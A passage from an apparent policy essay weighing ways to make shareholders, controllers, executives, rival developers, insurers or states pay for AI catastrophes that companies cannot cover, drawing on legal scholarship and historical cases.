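Hansmann and Kraakman admit that they have not proved their case. It depends on how many shareholders would find ways to avoid paying, whether other states and countries would enforce judgments against shareholders, and whether courts would award too much once they could reach shareholders' money. On the last point, they argue that judges might become more careful, knowing that thousands of individuals would have to pay a huge award. They have no detailed statistics or case studies on any of these questions, but conclude that defenders of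 limited liability should have to justify it.

Until 1931, California held shareholders liable for a pro rata share of all corporate debts, and its industry still grew. This shows that people will buy shares under such a rule, but not that the rule makes companies safer.

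## Could shareholders escape the rule, and would shares still trade?

A pro rata rule can make companies safer only if shareholders expect to pay. In 1992 two Stanford law professors argued that most of them wouldn't. Joseph Grundfest, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, predicted that shares in dangerous companies would end up with people American courts couldn't force to pay. Janet Cooper Alexander doubted that courts, especially state courts, had the power or procedures to collect from thousands of scattered shareholders.

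### How the shares could change hands

Grundfest's argument in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* relies on the same share carrying a different expected bill for different investors. The $1 trillion company in the earlier example has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. If that happened, its shareholders would owe the $9 trillion that the company couldn't pay, so their combined expected bill is $18 billion. An American pension fund with $1 million of the shares would face an expected bill of $18,000, while a foreign investor whose home courts don't enforce American judgments would face none.

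The pension fund can sell its shares to the foreign investor at a price that leaves them both better off. If it still wants to profit from the company, it can sign a total return swap, in which the other side pays the fund any dividends and any rise in the share price, and the fund pays interest and any fall in the price. The fund then gains and loses much as it did before, but it can lose no more than $1 million if the company fails. After a disaster, the court bills the foreign investor for $9 million, and the investor doesn't pay.

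If nearly all the shares move this way, buyers beyond the courts' reach will set the price. The shares will then sell for slightly less than they would under limited liability, because of the cost of evasion. The table shows how this affects the company's incentive to spend another $4.6 billion on safety, which would cut the chance of disaster to 0.02 percent.

| Cost of evading liability on all the shares | Discount for unpaid damages without the extra spending | Discount with the extra spending | Effect of the spending on the value of the shares |
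|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion is impossible | $18 billion | $1.8 billion | Gain of $13.4 billion |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $1.8 billion | Gain of $5.4 billion |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Loss of $2.8 billion |

Evasion can defeat the rule even if it costs money. In this example, shareholders would oppose the extra spending if evasion cost less than $4.6 billion, which is under half a percent of the company's value.

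### Closing the exits

In their reply, *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) argue that the outcome depends on how many shares the unreachable investors can hold. If they can hold only some of them, people who can pay must own the rest, and the price has to fall until those people are willing to buy. Swaps would then do no harm, and would even help by letting investors spread the risk of liability more widely.

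A company might try to escape the rule by cutting the number of ordinary shares and raising most of its money from convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares later. However, replacing 90 percent of the shares might not reduce the total that shareholders pay if the remaining 10 percent still belonged to thousands of people with enough money to cover the damages. The company would have to eliminate almost the whole market for its shares, and convertible bonds depend on that market for their value. Hansmann and Kraakman would also let courts treat such bonds as shares when a company seemed to have used them to avoid liability. Amazon's convertible notes in Anthropic would not automatically count as shares, since Amazon had ordinary reasons to hold them.

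Grundfest also imagined an investment bank creating a fund that owned only one dangerous company's shares. The fund would sell bonds and options to solvent investors, who would get the profits without formally owning any shares. A court could divide the liability among those investors according to how much each had put in. Courts had stopped similar schemes by bank shareholders trying to avoid double liability. A court could treat the pension fund's swap the same way if the foreign investor were really a shell company, but not if it were a wealthy family with its own reasons to buy.

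Hansmann and Kraakman admit that genuine foreign owners are the hardest case, because no change in American law can make a foreign court enforce a judgment. They suggest requiring companies in dangerous industries to keep about 60 percent of their shares with owners against whom American judgments can be enforced. These would include American residents, institutions with substantial American assets, and investors from countries that had agreed by treaty to let American courts hold them liable. A company could avoid the requirement by buying a very large amount of insurance. Grundfest objected that foreigners could buy shares through an American fund with no other assets, and Hansmann and Kraakman accepted that the rule would have to depend on who owned the fund.

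This answer would require the government to keep track of who owned each dangerous company, and the 60 percent minimum for reachable investors is, by their own account, arbitrary. At a company worth $1.75 trillion, unreachable foreign investors could still own $700 billion of the shares, and victims couldn't collect those investors' part of the damages. The effect on the share price would weaken less, because reachable investors would still have to be willing to own the other 60 percent. Insurers don't sell enough cover for an AI developer to use the insurance exemption, so the ownership limit could restrict how much it raised from foreign state funds.

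Grundfest's more general reason for doubt was that investors usually find a way around financial rules. He gave the example of Japanese insurance companies, which had to make certain payments out of current income and got around the restriction by buying shares for their dividends. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that regulators could have stopped much of this by counting dividends only on shares held for at least six months. They also point to corporate income tax. American companies can deduct interest but not dividends from their taxable profits, yet after most of a century they still had plenty of shares and still paid the tax. This is fair evidence that companies won't abolish their shares to avoid a cost, but it is less relevant to Grundfest's main worry, which is that the shares will survive but change owners.

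### Thousands of shareholders and one court

Alexander's objections apply when a single state adopts the rule. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated, often Delaware, governs relations between the company and its shareholders. If Illinois made shareholders pay for accidents in Illinois, Delaware could keep protecting them. The Constitution also requires some connection between a state and the people its courts order to pay, and a small shareholder in Massachusetts may have no connection to Illinois. Even if the Illinois courts could order her to pay, the victims might need a separate lawsuit to collect from each shareholder who refused.

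Hansmann and Kraakman answer that the doctrine is meant for matters such as shareholder votes and shouldn't cover injuries to outsiders. Their best precedents are cases under California's old pro rata rule. In *Thomas v. Matthiessen* (1914), investors had incorporated a company in Arizona and written limited liability into its charter, but planned to do business in California. The Supreme Court let California's rule apply to a shareholder who lived in another state. Alexander replied that these investors had in effect accepted California law. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that a state's power over companies incorporated elsewhere is unsettled, so Illinois could not count on winning.

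New York has since gone some way in this direction. It makes the ten largest shareholders of a company liable for unpaid wages, and in 2016 it extended the rule to companies incorporated in other states, according to *Deprogramming Corporations* (Pargendler, 2026). But the rule applies only to companies without publicly traded shares, so it isn't a test of whether a state can collect from many distant investors.

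A federal law would remove most of these difficulties, and both sides preferred one. Alexander described a statute that she thought would be constitutional and would fit with other reforms for handling mass accidents. Under it, all the victims would sue in one court, where the company would defend both itself and its shareholders. Afterwards, a shareholder could dispute only whether she had owned shares on the relevant date, and how many. Congress could make anyone who refused to pay cover the cost of collection as well.

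This kind of proceeding has a precedent in the creditors' bill, which Carney describes. A court decided in a single case what the company and each of its shareholders owed, and the decision bound even shareholders who lived in other states, unless they had a personal defence such as mistaken identity. Alexander's objection is therefore strong against reform by a single state, but against a federal rule it amounts to the difficulty of getting Congress to act.

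Collection also worked fairly well for banks with double liability. Courts recovered 50.8 percent of what they charged shareholders, according to an estimate that Carney cites, and many of those who didn't pay were probably insolvent. In the earlier example of a company that owed both lenders and victims, collecting more than a sixth would leave the victims better off than they are now. But bank shareholders' bills were capped, which made them easier to pay.

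Small shareholders are most likely to escape when the shortfall is modest. Someone with $1,000 of shares might owe $50 after an accident slightly larger than the company could pay for, and nobody would sue over that. After the $10 trillion disaster, she would owe $9,000. That would be worth suing for, but the main problem would be whether she could pay it.

### American Express and California

If investors refused to buy shares that carried liability, it would hardly matter whether courts could collect. American Express is the best evidence that investors will buy them. The company was an unincorporated association from 1850 until 1965, and its shareholders were liable for its debts in proportion to their holdings. The economist Peter Grossman (not the Grossman of the bank-failure study) studied the market for its shares in a 1995 article. According to Carney's summary, the company had as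 many as 25,000 shareholders, only one of whom owned 10 percent. The shares traded easily, and Grossman found none of the odd pricing that theorists had predicted.

American Express's shares did not end up with a few people who had nothing to lose, but investors may have seen little danger in owning them. Carney points out that the company mainly sold traveller's cheques and credit cards, which don't injure anyone. Then in 1963 it emerged that a subsidiary had certified huge stocks of soybean oil that did not exist. Claims came to more than twice the company's net assets, and the share price fell by almost half. People went on trading the shares, and Warren Buffett's investment partnership bought about 5 percent of the company. American Express adopted limited liability in 1965, though it isn't clear that the scandal was the reason.

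If investors had been paying less for shares because of California's pro rata rule, prices should have risen when the rule ended in 1931. *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California*, by the finance scholar Mark Weinstein, found no such rise. Schley used this result against the whole theory of limited liability.

The rule could easily have lowered share prices by too little to detect. Suppose a company had a 0.5 percent chance each year of failing with unpaid debts equal to a fifth of the value of its shares. The rule would have cost shareholders, on average, 0.1 percent of the value of their shares each year, and abolishing it would have raised the price by about 1.25 percent if investors discounted the future at 8 percent. During the crash of the early 1930s, shares often moved more than that in a day. California shows that shares can trade actively under pro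 rata liability when investors expect to owe little, but we can't tell from it what would happen to shares in a company that might cause a catastrophe.

### Victorian bank shares

British bank shareholders faced a harsher rule, under which those who could pay had to cover those who couldn't. Many people still bought the shares. One study that Carney describes found that banks with unlimited liability held most of Scotland's banking assets, and that their shareholders earned higher returns in exchange for the risk. Another found that the average bank with limited liability was ten times as large as the average unlimited bank, and that all the unlimited banks switched to limited liability when the law allowed it. Both findings can be true if there were many unlimited banks. Together they suggest that unlimited liability made capital more expensive but not unavailable.

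It also mattered who the other shareholders were. Depositors in Scottish unlimited banks received a list of the bank's shareholders but no information about its assets. A bank's directors could usually refuse to register a buyer who seemed too poor. Contrary to Grundfest's prediction, this kept the shares with people who could pay, but it also made the shares harder to sell. A pro rata rule would remove the other shareholders' reason to keep poor buyers out. Victims would still have a reason to keep them out, but they have no say in who buys the shares.

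The City of Glasgow Bank's collapse showed how badly the harsher rule could hurt shareholders. The bank failed in October 1878 after its directors had hidden large losses for years. Its 1,819 shareholders first had to pay £500 for every £100 of stock they owned. Many could not, so the liquidators demanded another £2,250 per £100 of stock from those who still had money. Only 254 shareholders remained solvent, though the bank's creditors were eventually repaid. Under a pro rata rule, shareholders would have owed only about as much as the first demand.

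The share price had given little warning, partly because the directors published false accounts and used the bank's money to buy its own shares. This is a problem for the pro rata proposal, which relies on the share price to make managers careful. The Glasgow shareholders had strong reason to watch their bank, but most of them still didn't know what it was doing.

After the failure, Parliament made it easier for banks to limit their shareholders' liability, and Scottish banks switched to shares that carried a fixed liability beyond the money already invested. Many industrial companies had sold such shares since the 1850s, as Carney notes, and some British banks kept them until the 1960s. Victorian investors would evidently accept liability beyond their investment if they knew the most they could owe, but a pro rata rule for accidents sets no maximum.

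### Charging owners in Brazil

Brazil still protects shareholders from most business debts, but its courts can hold owners liable for unpaid wages and for harm to consumers or the environment. Pargendler (2019) traces how these exceptions grew from the 1940s onwards. Courts usually apply joint and several liability. Disputes over whether owners are liable are common. A 2017 search found more than 42,000 decisions discussing the question in São Paulo's state appeal court alone, compared with roughly 9,000 to 11,000 in American databases.

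The rules have made some shares harder to sell. Labour courts have held people liable after they sold their shares, and business groups have hesitated to sell subsidiaries with long-term consumer contracts for fear of claims years later. Courts also used to make one company pay another's workers because the two shared a shareholder, a particular problem for private equity and venture capital funds. A 2017 reform ended that practice and, unless there was fraud, protected former shareholders from workers' claims filed more than two years after the sale. Most of this trouble came from uncertainty about who would owe what, which supports Hansmann and Kraakman's plan to determine liability as of a single date.

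Brazilian banks offer some evidence on who ends up owning the shares. When the central bank takes over a failing bank, the controlling shareholders owe the failing bank's debts even if they did nothing wrong. Yet all Brazilian banks have controlling shareholders, so the rule has not driven wealthy owners away. When fraud nearly destroyed Banco PanAmericano, its owner, the television host Silvio Santos, put up his shares in 34 companies as security for a rescue loan, although he had taken no part in running the bank. Most Brazilian companies have a controlling shareholder, however, so Pargendler's account does not show that liability is the reason banks have them.

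Brazil also had to deal with owners who were out of reach. *Overcoming Corporate Separateness* (Pargendler and Pasqualeto, 2026) found that in 1937 Brazil made parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' debts to workers, partly because foreign groups were using local subsidiaries to avoid those debts. The labour code of 1943 made the other companies in the group liable as well. A worker could therefore collect from any group company with assets in Brazil, without going to a foreign court.

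Nearly all of these cases involve private companies with few owners, and it is largely untested whether the courts would hold small shareholders of a listed company liable. The courts have also made it harder for creditors to collect ordinary commercial debts from a company's owners. According to Barnett, in *The Thinly Veiled Truth About Limited Liability in Brazil*, a creditor must now prove that the owners misused the company or mixed its assets with their own, and showing that the company is insolvent is not enough.

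### What has changed since 1992

Finding the shareholders of a listed American company has become much easier. Brokers keep electronic records of who owned which shares on any date, and they already report their customers' sales to the tax authorities. Index funds also make collection easier. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street manage around a fifth of the shares in a typical large American company, so a court could collect around a fifth of the bill from funds run by these three firms.

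If one of those funds had 1 percent of its money in the company from the worked example, it would owe 9 percent of its assets after the $10 trillion disaster. Its investors would have reason to withdraw before the fund recorded the debt, which would leave a larger bill for those who stayed. The fund could deduct an estimate at once, but nobody would know the true figure for years. Carney warns that savers might abandon funds altogether because funds are such easy targets. Grundfest expected the funds to move abroad, but a fund that sells to American savers through American brokers can't easily escape American courts.

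Derivatives markets have grown enormously, but they offer only limited help in evading the rule. Archegos, a private investment firm that collapsed in 2021, used swaps to bet tens of billions of dollars on a handful of listed companies while its banks held the shares. Under a pro rata rule, those banks would have owed the damages. They had plenty of assets in the United States, so they would have charged Archegos for the risk. A swap avoids liability only when courts cannot collect from whoever holds the shares, and they can collect from most of the firms that sell swaps on a large scale.

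Foreign ownership is a bigger threat to the rule than it was in 1992, because foreigners now own a much larger part of the American stock market. Pargendler adds that some of the places that compete to register companies also hide who owns them. Private companies are another weak point. Many investors bought into OpenAI and Anthropic through vehicles that held shares in only one company. These vehicles resemble the fund that Grundfest imagined, but investors usually used them because they had no other way to get the shares. A court could hardly treat every such vehicle as an attempt to avoid liability, so the law would have to hold the investors behind them liable whatever their motive.

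Large, well-known owners may not try to escape the rule. Pargendler notes that Exxon never used limited liability to avoid paying for its subsidiary's Exxon Valdez oil spill, probably because the public was so angry. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a BP subsidiary at first pleaded limited means, but BP's parent company later guaranteed a $20.8 billion settlement. Both companies could afford to pay and had customers they wanted to keep, which is also true of Amazon and Google, which together own 28 percent of Anthropic.

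Some owners could not pay their share of the damages. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns about a quarter of OpenAI and has little other wealth. If a disaster made its shares worthless, a court could order it to pay a quarter of the unpaid damages, but victims would collect almost nothing from it.

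## Which reforms would charge someone other than every shareholder?

Under a pro rata rule, victims may have to collect from thousands of shareholders, some of them abroad. Other proposals would charge a smaller group, such as the company's controllers, executives or competitors, or would take money from the company before a disaster. The ideal payer would have plenty of money and some power to prevent the harm, but few candidates have both.

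### Controllers

In *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Mendelson (2002) proposes keeping limited liability for small investors but making any shareholder with the "capacity to control" a company pay all the tort damages that the company cannot. If two shareholders qualify, victims could collect from either, and the one who pays could recover part of the money from the other.

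Limited liability spares small shareholders the cost of monitoring managers, but a controlling shareholder usually monitors them already. Mendelson adds that a controlling shareholder can push cautious managers to take risks and often gets benefits that other shareholders don't. Liability in proportion to its shares may therefore be too small to deter it from pushing for those risks.

Suppose a parent company owns 40 percent of a chemical maker. A new plant would earn the chemical maker $20 million and save the parent $5 million on supplies, but it would do $30 million of expected harm that the chemical maker couldn't pay for. The parent would gain $13 million: $8 million as its share of the profit, plus the $5 million saving. Under pro rata liability, it would expect to owe 40 percent of the harm, or $12 million, so it would want the plant even though the harm exceeds the total benefit.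 Under controller liability, it would expect to owe the full $30 million and would reject the plant.

The same rule can block worthwhile projects. If the expected harm were only $15 million, society would gain from the plant, but the parent would reject the plant because it would pay for all the harm and get only about half the benefit. Insurance could solve this by spreading the cost among all shareholders. Mendelson concedes that the rule could deter too much where insurance is unavailable, as it mostly is for AI catastrophes.

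A majority shareholder would always count as a controller. For smaller stakes, a court would decide based on the facts, perhaps with help from expert witnesses. The American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers and judges, presumes control above 25 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has noted a common belief that 20 percent of the votes is usually enough for control. A pension fund with 8 percent would stay protected even if its votes once decided the election of a director.

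Controller liability would have made a difference at Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants. Dow Chemical and Corning each owned half of the company and filled its board with their own current and former officers and directors. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995 while facing lawsuits over the implants, and courts refused to pierce the corporate veil. The rule would have made both parents liable for whatever Dow Corning couldn't pay, and Dow Chemical alone was worth $8 billion to $9 billion. But critics said the verdicts rested on weak science, so the rule might also have made the parents pay for courts' mistakes.

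Investors can easily avoid a fixed ownership threshold for liability. *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability* (Glynn 2004) predicts that some would restructure the business to keep control without the liability, while others would reduce their stakes to below the threshold. If pension funds reduced theirs, companies would lose shareholders who monitor managers.

LoPucki proposes a federal statute that would instead hold liable whoever controlled the company, whether or not they owned shares. It would apply to the controller at the time of the wrongful act, even if the harm came later. Someone who ordered a careless release could not escape liability by selling the company before anyone was hurt. Victims could usually collect through a single lawsuit.

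The statute also addresses the problem of foreign investors that Grundfest raised. Controllers anywhere in the world would have to accept the authority of American courts before their companies could do business in the United States, and those who didn't pay a judgment could no longer do business there. LoPucki would add diplomatic sanctions against countries that shielded them. These threats should work well against a foreign conglomerate that needs American customers, but they would have much less effect on a founder whom the disaster had already ruined.

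Charging only shareholders who exercise control gives large owners a reason to stay passive. An investor that could have stopped a dangerous release might decide it was safer not to get involved. Mendelson's version avoids this problem by charging owners who could have taken control but didn't.

Courts might be able to hold controllers liable in some cases without new legislation. Mendelson suggests that they could loosen the rules on veil piercing, and C.D. Howe Institute's *Corporate executives should have more personal liability for a company’s actions* recommends a narrow exception for controllers because Canada's legislators are unlikely to act. Glynn is more doubtful, because American statutes protect controlling and passive shareholders alike and courts almost never pierce the veil on the basis of control alone.

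### Who controls Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet?

At least two parties seem able to control Anthropic. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody can outvote the seven co-founders on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, however, elects most of the board. Under LoPucki's statute, a court would have to find out who was actually directing the company when it made the mistake, most likely the founders.

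Neither the founders nor the trustees could pay much. If Anthropic collapsed, each founder would lose about $20 billion of shares under any rule. If each also had $1 billion elsewhere, controller liability would raise their possible losses by only 5 percent. After the $5 trillion disaster described earlier, victims would collect another $7 billion from the founders towards a shortfall of about $4.8 trillion. The trustees may have little money, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, which would make the rule even weaker. Amazon and Google could pay far more, but their stakes are below 20 percent and carry almost no votes.

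The OpenAI Foundation would probably count as a controller under either proposal because it appoints OpenAI's board, but it could pay very little. Microsoft's position is less clear because its stake of about 27 percent is above the American Law Institute's threshold, but it doesn't choose the board. If Microsoft is worth $3 trillion, victims' access to most of that sum could depend on how a court read the word "capacity". Microsoft could reduce its risk of liability beforehand by selling about a quarter of its stake, bringing it to roughly 20 percent.

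Controller liability would stop Alphabet, which controls Google DeepMind, from leaving a disaster's costs with a thinly funded subsidiary. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who control Alphabet through their votes, would owe money only if the damage exceeded everything Alphabet had, and by then their Alphabet shares would be worthless. Controller liability is therefore much more useful against a rich parent company than against founders with most of their wealth in the business.

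### Executives

Glynn would make a company's highest-ranking officers, instead of its shareholders, owe any damages that the company couldn't pay. Employers already pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, and the proposal extends this principle to officers. Officers know more about the company's risks than shareholders do, and they can decide how much insurance it buys. Every company also has at least one person acting as its chief, so owners couldn't avoid the rule by rearranging their shares.

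Hansmann and Kraakman rejected personal liability for top executives because careful people might refuse the job or become too cautious. Glynn replies that these executives now change jobs more easily and receive much of their pay in forms that reward risk. This makes excessive caution less likely, but personal liability must then counteract strong incentives to take risks.

In the earlier worked example, spending another $4.6 billion on safety would save shareholders $1.8 billion in expected damages, leaving them $2.8 billion worse off. An executive with 1 percent of the shares would lose $28 million. The spending would also cut the chance of disaster from 0.2 to 0.02 percent, but if she had $1 billion outside the company, that would reduce her expected personal liability by only $1.8 million. She would still oppose the spending unless lowering her risk of personal ruin were worth the other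 $26 million to her.

Giorgos Tsetis, an entrepreneur who invests in Anthropic and xAI, made a narrower proposal in October 2026. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026), he wants consequences for executives who release systems they know to be seriously dangerous, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators. The month before, leaders of several large AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising risk controls and independent audits.

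Tsetis says that personal liability in the supplement business made him look for dangers that weren't on any safety checklist. This is one founder's experience, and the effects of supplements are much easier to study than those of AI. A rule that punishes only executives who knew of a danger could lead staff to avoid putting bad news in writing. Glynn's rule avoids that problem because executives would owe the money whether or not they knew.

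Tsetis leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. The choice matters for the largest disasters, because a prison sentence can frighten someone who could never pay the damages, although it doesn't compensate victims.

### Owners, up to a fixed sum

Double liability seems to have made American bankers more careful. A modern version could use callable capital, which shareholders promise in advance and pay only if the company needs it. Venture funds already work this way with their own investors, who promise a sum and hand it over in stages.

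The old limit on liability, the face value of the shares, would need changing, because American technology companies usually set face value at a fraction of a cent. Suppose the law instead made shareholders liable for a further $83 per Anthropic share, the price in its public offering. They would owe at most about $1.5 trillion. If courts collected half of that, as they did from bank shareholders, victims of the $5 trillion disaster would get nearly $1 trillion in total, even if the business collapsed. That is about 20 cents on the dollar, compared with less than 5 cents under present law.

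Courts might still be able to collect from shareholders during a financial crisis. Verstein (2024), in *Incorporating Responsibility*, cites research showing that from 1930 to 1934 courts recovered about the same proportion of what national-bank shareholders owed as at other times. But an AI disaster could reduce the value of shareholders' other investments just when they had to pay.

The great advantage for a diversified investor is that the liability has a known limit. A fund that had put 1 percent of its money into the company at the offer price would owe at most another 1 percent. The limit is also the main weakness, since shareholders would have no financial reason to care about harm beyond it. In the worked example, doubling the shareholders' stake from $1 trillion to $2 trillion would raise their preferred safety budget from $4.6 billion to $6 billion and halve the remaining risk,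 but that risk would still be five times what is best for society.

### Rival companies

If one insurance company fails, state guaranty associations make other insurers cover its customers' claims. Friedman (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. A formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue would determine how much each owed.

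Suppose a developer causes $1 trillion of harm and can pay only $200 billion. A rival liable for 40 percent of the remainder would owe $320 billion. If the chance of this disaster is 0.2 percent a year, the rival's expected cost is $640 million a year. Reducing the chance to 0.02 percent would save it $576 million a year, so it might develop a tool for detecting dangerous behaviour in models and give it to its competitors. Under present law it has much less reason to do so.

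Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices, pay for outside audits and perhaps insure one another, as some large American law firms do. Exempting such agreements from competition rules would remove a legal obstacle to them, but regulators would have to make sure the companies didn't also use the exemption to fix prices or exclude new competitors.

The arrangement would make much more money available to pay for a disaster than a rule confined to shareholders. Google might have to use its advertising profits to pay for an Anthropic disaster because it develops frontier models itself, and it could owe far more than its 13.4 percent stake in Anthropic would suggest. A single disaster could therefore bankrupt several developers, including careful ones, and anyone who had invested in all of them would lose money on each.

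The developer that caused the disaster would have no more to lose than it does now, so any improvement in its behaviour would have to come from pressure by its rivals. They would need to see how it tests its models, but it has commercial reasons to keep its testing secret. The formula may not help much either, because computing power and revenue measure a company's size better than how careful it is. A large developer that doubled its safety budget might owe just as much as before.

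Friedman would normally make rivals pay only after the responsible company had used up its own money. An exception might keep a failing company in business if it were close to a safety breakthrough, or if a more reckless competitor might otherwise hire its staff. But the rescue would also protect the shareholders who had profited from the company's carelessness, unless the company had to repay its rivals later. Friedman also concedes that the proposal would achieve little if courts rarely held developers liable.

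### The company, before a disaster

Governments could instead require an AI company to keep a minimum amount of capital. This gives shareholders more to lose and keeps some money available for victims. But a company would need $10 trillion to pay for the whole harm in the worked example. Simkovic also warns that capital requirements can keep out useful small companies, although this matters less if the rule covers only activities known to be very dangerous.

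Compulsory insurance requires less of the company's own money. Shavell's 2005 article shows that it makes companies safer if insurers can see how careful each company is, but can make companies more careless if insurers can't. The worked example shows how large the difference could be.

| | Insurer can see the safety spending | Insurer cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Company spends on safety | $9.2 billion | Nothing |
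| Chance of disaster | 0.02% | 2% |
| Fair premium for full cover | $2 billion | $200 billion |

If the insurer can see how much the company spends on safety, each extra dollar lowers the premium, so the company spends what society would want. If the insurer can't see this, the company pays the same premium however careful it is and has no financial reason to spend anything on safety. An insurer that expected this would charge $200 billion, and the company would probably have to close.

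Trout gives examples of insurers that inspected their customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. But competing insurers have also charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to satisfy checklists instead of becoming safer. Trout therefore recommends requiring the main AI developers to buy catastrophe-only insurance from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers.

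A sole insurer would have no competitors to undercut, and the developers that owned it would lose money if one of them was careless. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, which would add little outside money or scrutiny. But a mutual with a handful of members would get most of its money from the developers themselves, so a multi-trillion-dollar disaster would bankrupt it.

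Simkovic similarly argues that compulsory cover from ordinary insurers moves the judgment-proof problem from the company to its insurer, which may also run out of money. AIG nearly did in 2008, before the American government rescued it. The government could instead make companies insure only thin slices of the risk, such as 5 percent of the losses between $10 billion and $11 billion, and use the premiums to work out what it should charge for the rest. But an insurer could quote a low price for the slice to win more profitable business from the same company.

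### Charging for near misses

Courts can collect damages for a small accident while the company still has the money to pay. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, proposes using such cases to charge companies for the larger disasters they risked. If a model caused limited harm that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost. These would reflect the expected cost of disasters too large for anyone to pay for afterwards.

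Weil imagines a system that might have killed a million people, with a probability of 0.01 percent, or wiped out humanity, with a probability of 0.0001 percent. American regulators value preventing a death at about $10 million. At that value, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion and the second has an expected cost of $80 billion, counting only the eight billion people now alive. The company would owe $81 billion on top of ordinary damages, even though neither disaster had happened.

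The fewer such risks led to lawsuits, the more the court would have to award in each case. If half of them led to lawsuits, it would have to award $162 billion in damages per case for companies to pay the full expected cost on average. If only one in a hundred did, it would have to award $8.1 trillion. No company could pay that, so limited liability would again cap what shareholders lost. The proposal therefore works best if small accidents are common and resemble the catastrophes people fear.

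Only this proposal would make a company pay for risking extinction, because it collects the money before any extinction happens. It would leave limited liability unchanged, and shareholders would pay only through a lower share price.

However, American courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution limits their size relative to ordinary damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times ordinary damages. A near miss that did $50 million of damage would usually lead to less than $500 million in punitive damages, far below $81 billion. Congress could relax the recklessness requirement but could not remove the constitutional limit.

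Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that had never happened, and experts would give them very different answers. Weil thinks juries need to be right only on average, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. That is reasonable if some estimates are too high and others too low. But if a jury had heard a case about the intrusions by OpenAI's models in July 2026, it would have had no earlier catastrophes on which to base its estimate, and could have been wrong by a factor of a thousand.

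### The state that grants limited liability

States compete to register companies and collect fees from them, but they don't pay when those companies leave victims uncompensated. Verstein proposes making the state of incorporation cover a company's unpaid tort damages. The state would then have a reason to charge dangerous companies more, require them to buy insurance, or make their shareholders contribute. Space law offers a precedent in a treaty, ratified by 98 countries, that makes a country pay for damage on the ground from objects launched from its territory, even if a private company launched them.

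The proposal suits ordinary accidents. In one New York case, a taxi seriously injured a pedestrian, John Walkovszky. The taxi's owner had divided 20 cabs among ten companies with almost no other assets. A state government could easily have paid the unpaid part of his claim. Delaware earns about $2 billion a year from registering companies. Covering a $1 billion shortfall would cost it about $1,000 per resident, which Verstein considers manageable.

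Anthropic's filing shows that it is a Delaware company. If it collapsed after a $5 trillion disaster, the unpaid damages would come to about $4.7 million per Delaware resident. The state could not pay that, so it would be judgment-proof too. Liability would give Delaware some reason to supervise Anthropic, but a company facing strict rules there could move to a state more willing to take the risk.

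Simkovic would instead have the government charge companies an annual fee for limited liability, which they could avoid by giving up the protection. The fee would start at 4 to 5 percent of revenue or spending, whichever was greater. If nearly all the companies in an industry paid, the government would conclude that they knew their business was dangerous, raise their fee and examine the industry more closely. If few paid, the fee would fall.

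Anthropic's revenue and operating loss imply that it spent about $17.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it would owe a fee of roughly $2.8 billion to $3.5 billion a year. The protection was worth $18 billion to the shareholders in the worked example, so if Anthropic's risks were similar, it would pay the fee and carry on. Extra spending on safety wouldn't lower the fee, which depends on the company's size and industry.

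The fee is also meant to reveal what companies know. In an industry with thousands of companies, each has reason to choose honestly, because its choice hardly affects the industry's future price. With only five frontier developers, each would know that its choice could raise the price for all of them. Simkovic concedes that companies in such a small group might collude. The government might also classify frontier developers with ordinary software companies at first, although the software companies would have a strong reason to explain why their products were less dangerous.

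### How the proposals compare

The table uses Anthropic as the example where it gives a figure.

| Who pays | Most that the rule could reach | Effect on diversified investors | Ease of collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | Possibly trillions from a rich parent company, but little from founders, trustees or a charity | None, unless they own shares in a parent that has to pay | Usually one lawsuit, with disputes over who had control |
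| Top executives | Their personal wealth, at most a few billion dollars in most cases | Slightly lower returns if executives demand more pay | Easy to find them, but they can't pay for a catastrophe |
| Shareholders, up to a fixed sum | About $1.5 trillion if each share carries another $83 | A further loss with a known limit | Many defendants; courts collected about half from bank shareholders |
| Rival developers | The rivals' combined assets, possibly trillions | Losses on every developer they own | Few payers, but several could fail together |
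| The company, through capital rules or insurance | The required capital or the limit of the policy | Lower returns because of premiums and idle capital | Easy if the money is set aside and the insurer survives |
| The company, after a near miss | The value of a healthy company in theory, but usually less than ten times ordinary damages under present law | A lower share price, but no bill | Easy while the company is solvent |
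| The state of incorporation | Whatever its taxpayers can bear | Slightly lower returns if registration fees rise | Easy for ordinary accidents, unrealistic for trillions |
| The company, through a yearly charge for limited liability | About $3 billion a year | Slightly lower returns | As easy as a tax, but the government gets the money |

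## What would owner liability do to an equity-funded AI company?

Suppose a company worth $1.75 trillion, funded almost entirely by selling shares, causes $5 trillion of harm and then collapses. Its victims get $200 billion from what is left, slightly less than in the earlier example, so $4.8 trillion goes unpaid. Under pro rata liability, shareholders would lose their $1.75 trillion and also owe the $4.8 trillion, or about $2.74 for every dollar of shares they held.

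A saver with $10,000 in the company's shares would lose that money and owe about $27,400 more. An investor with 10 percent of the company would lose $175 billion and owe another $480 billion.

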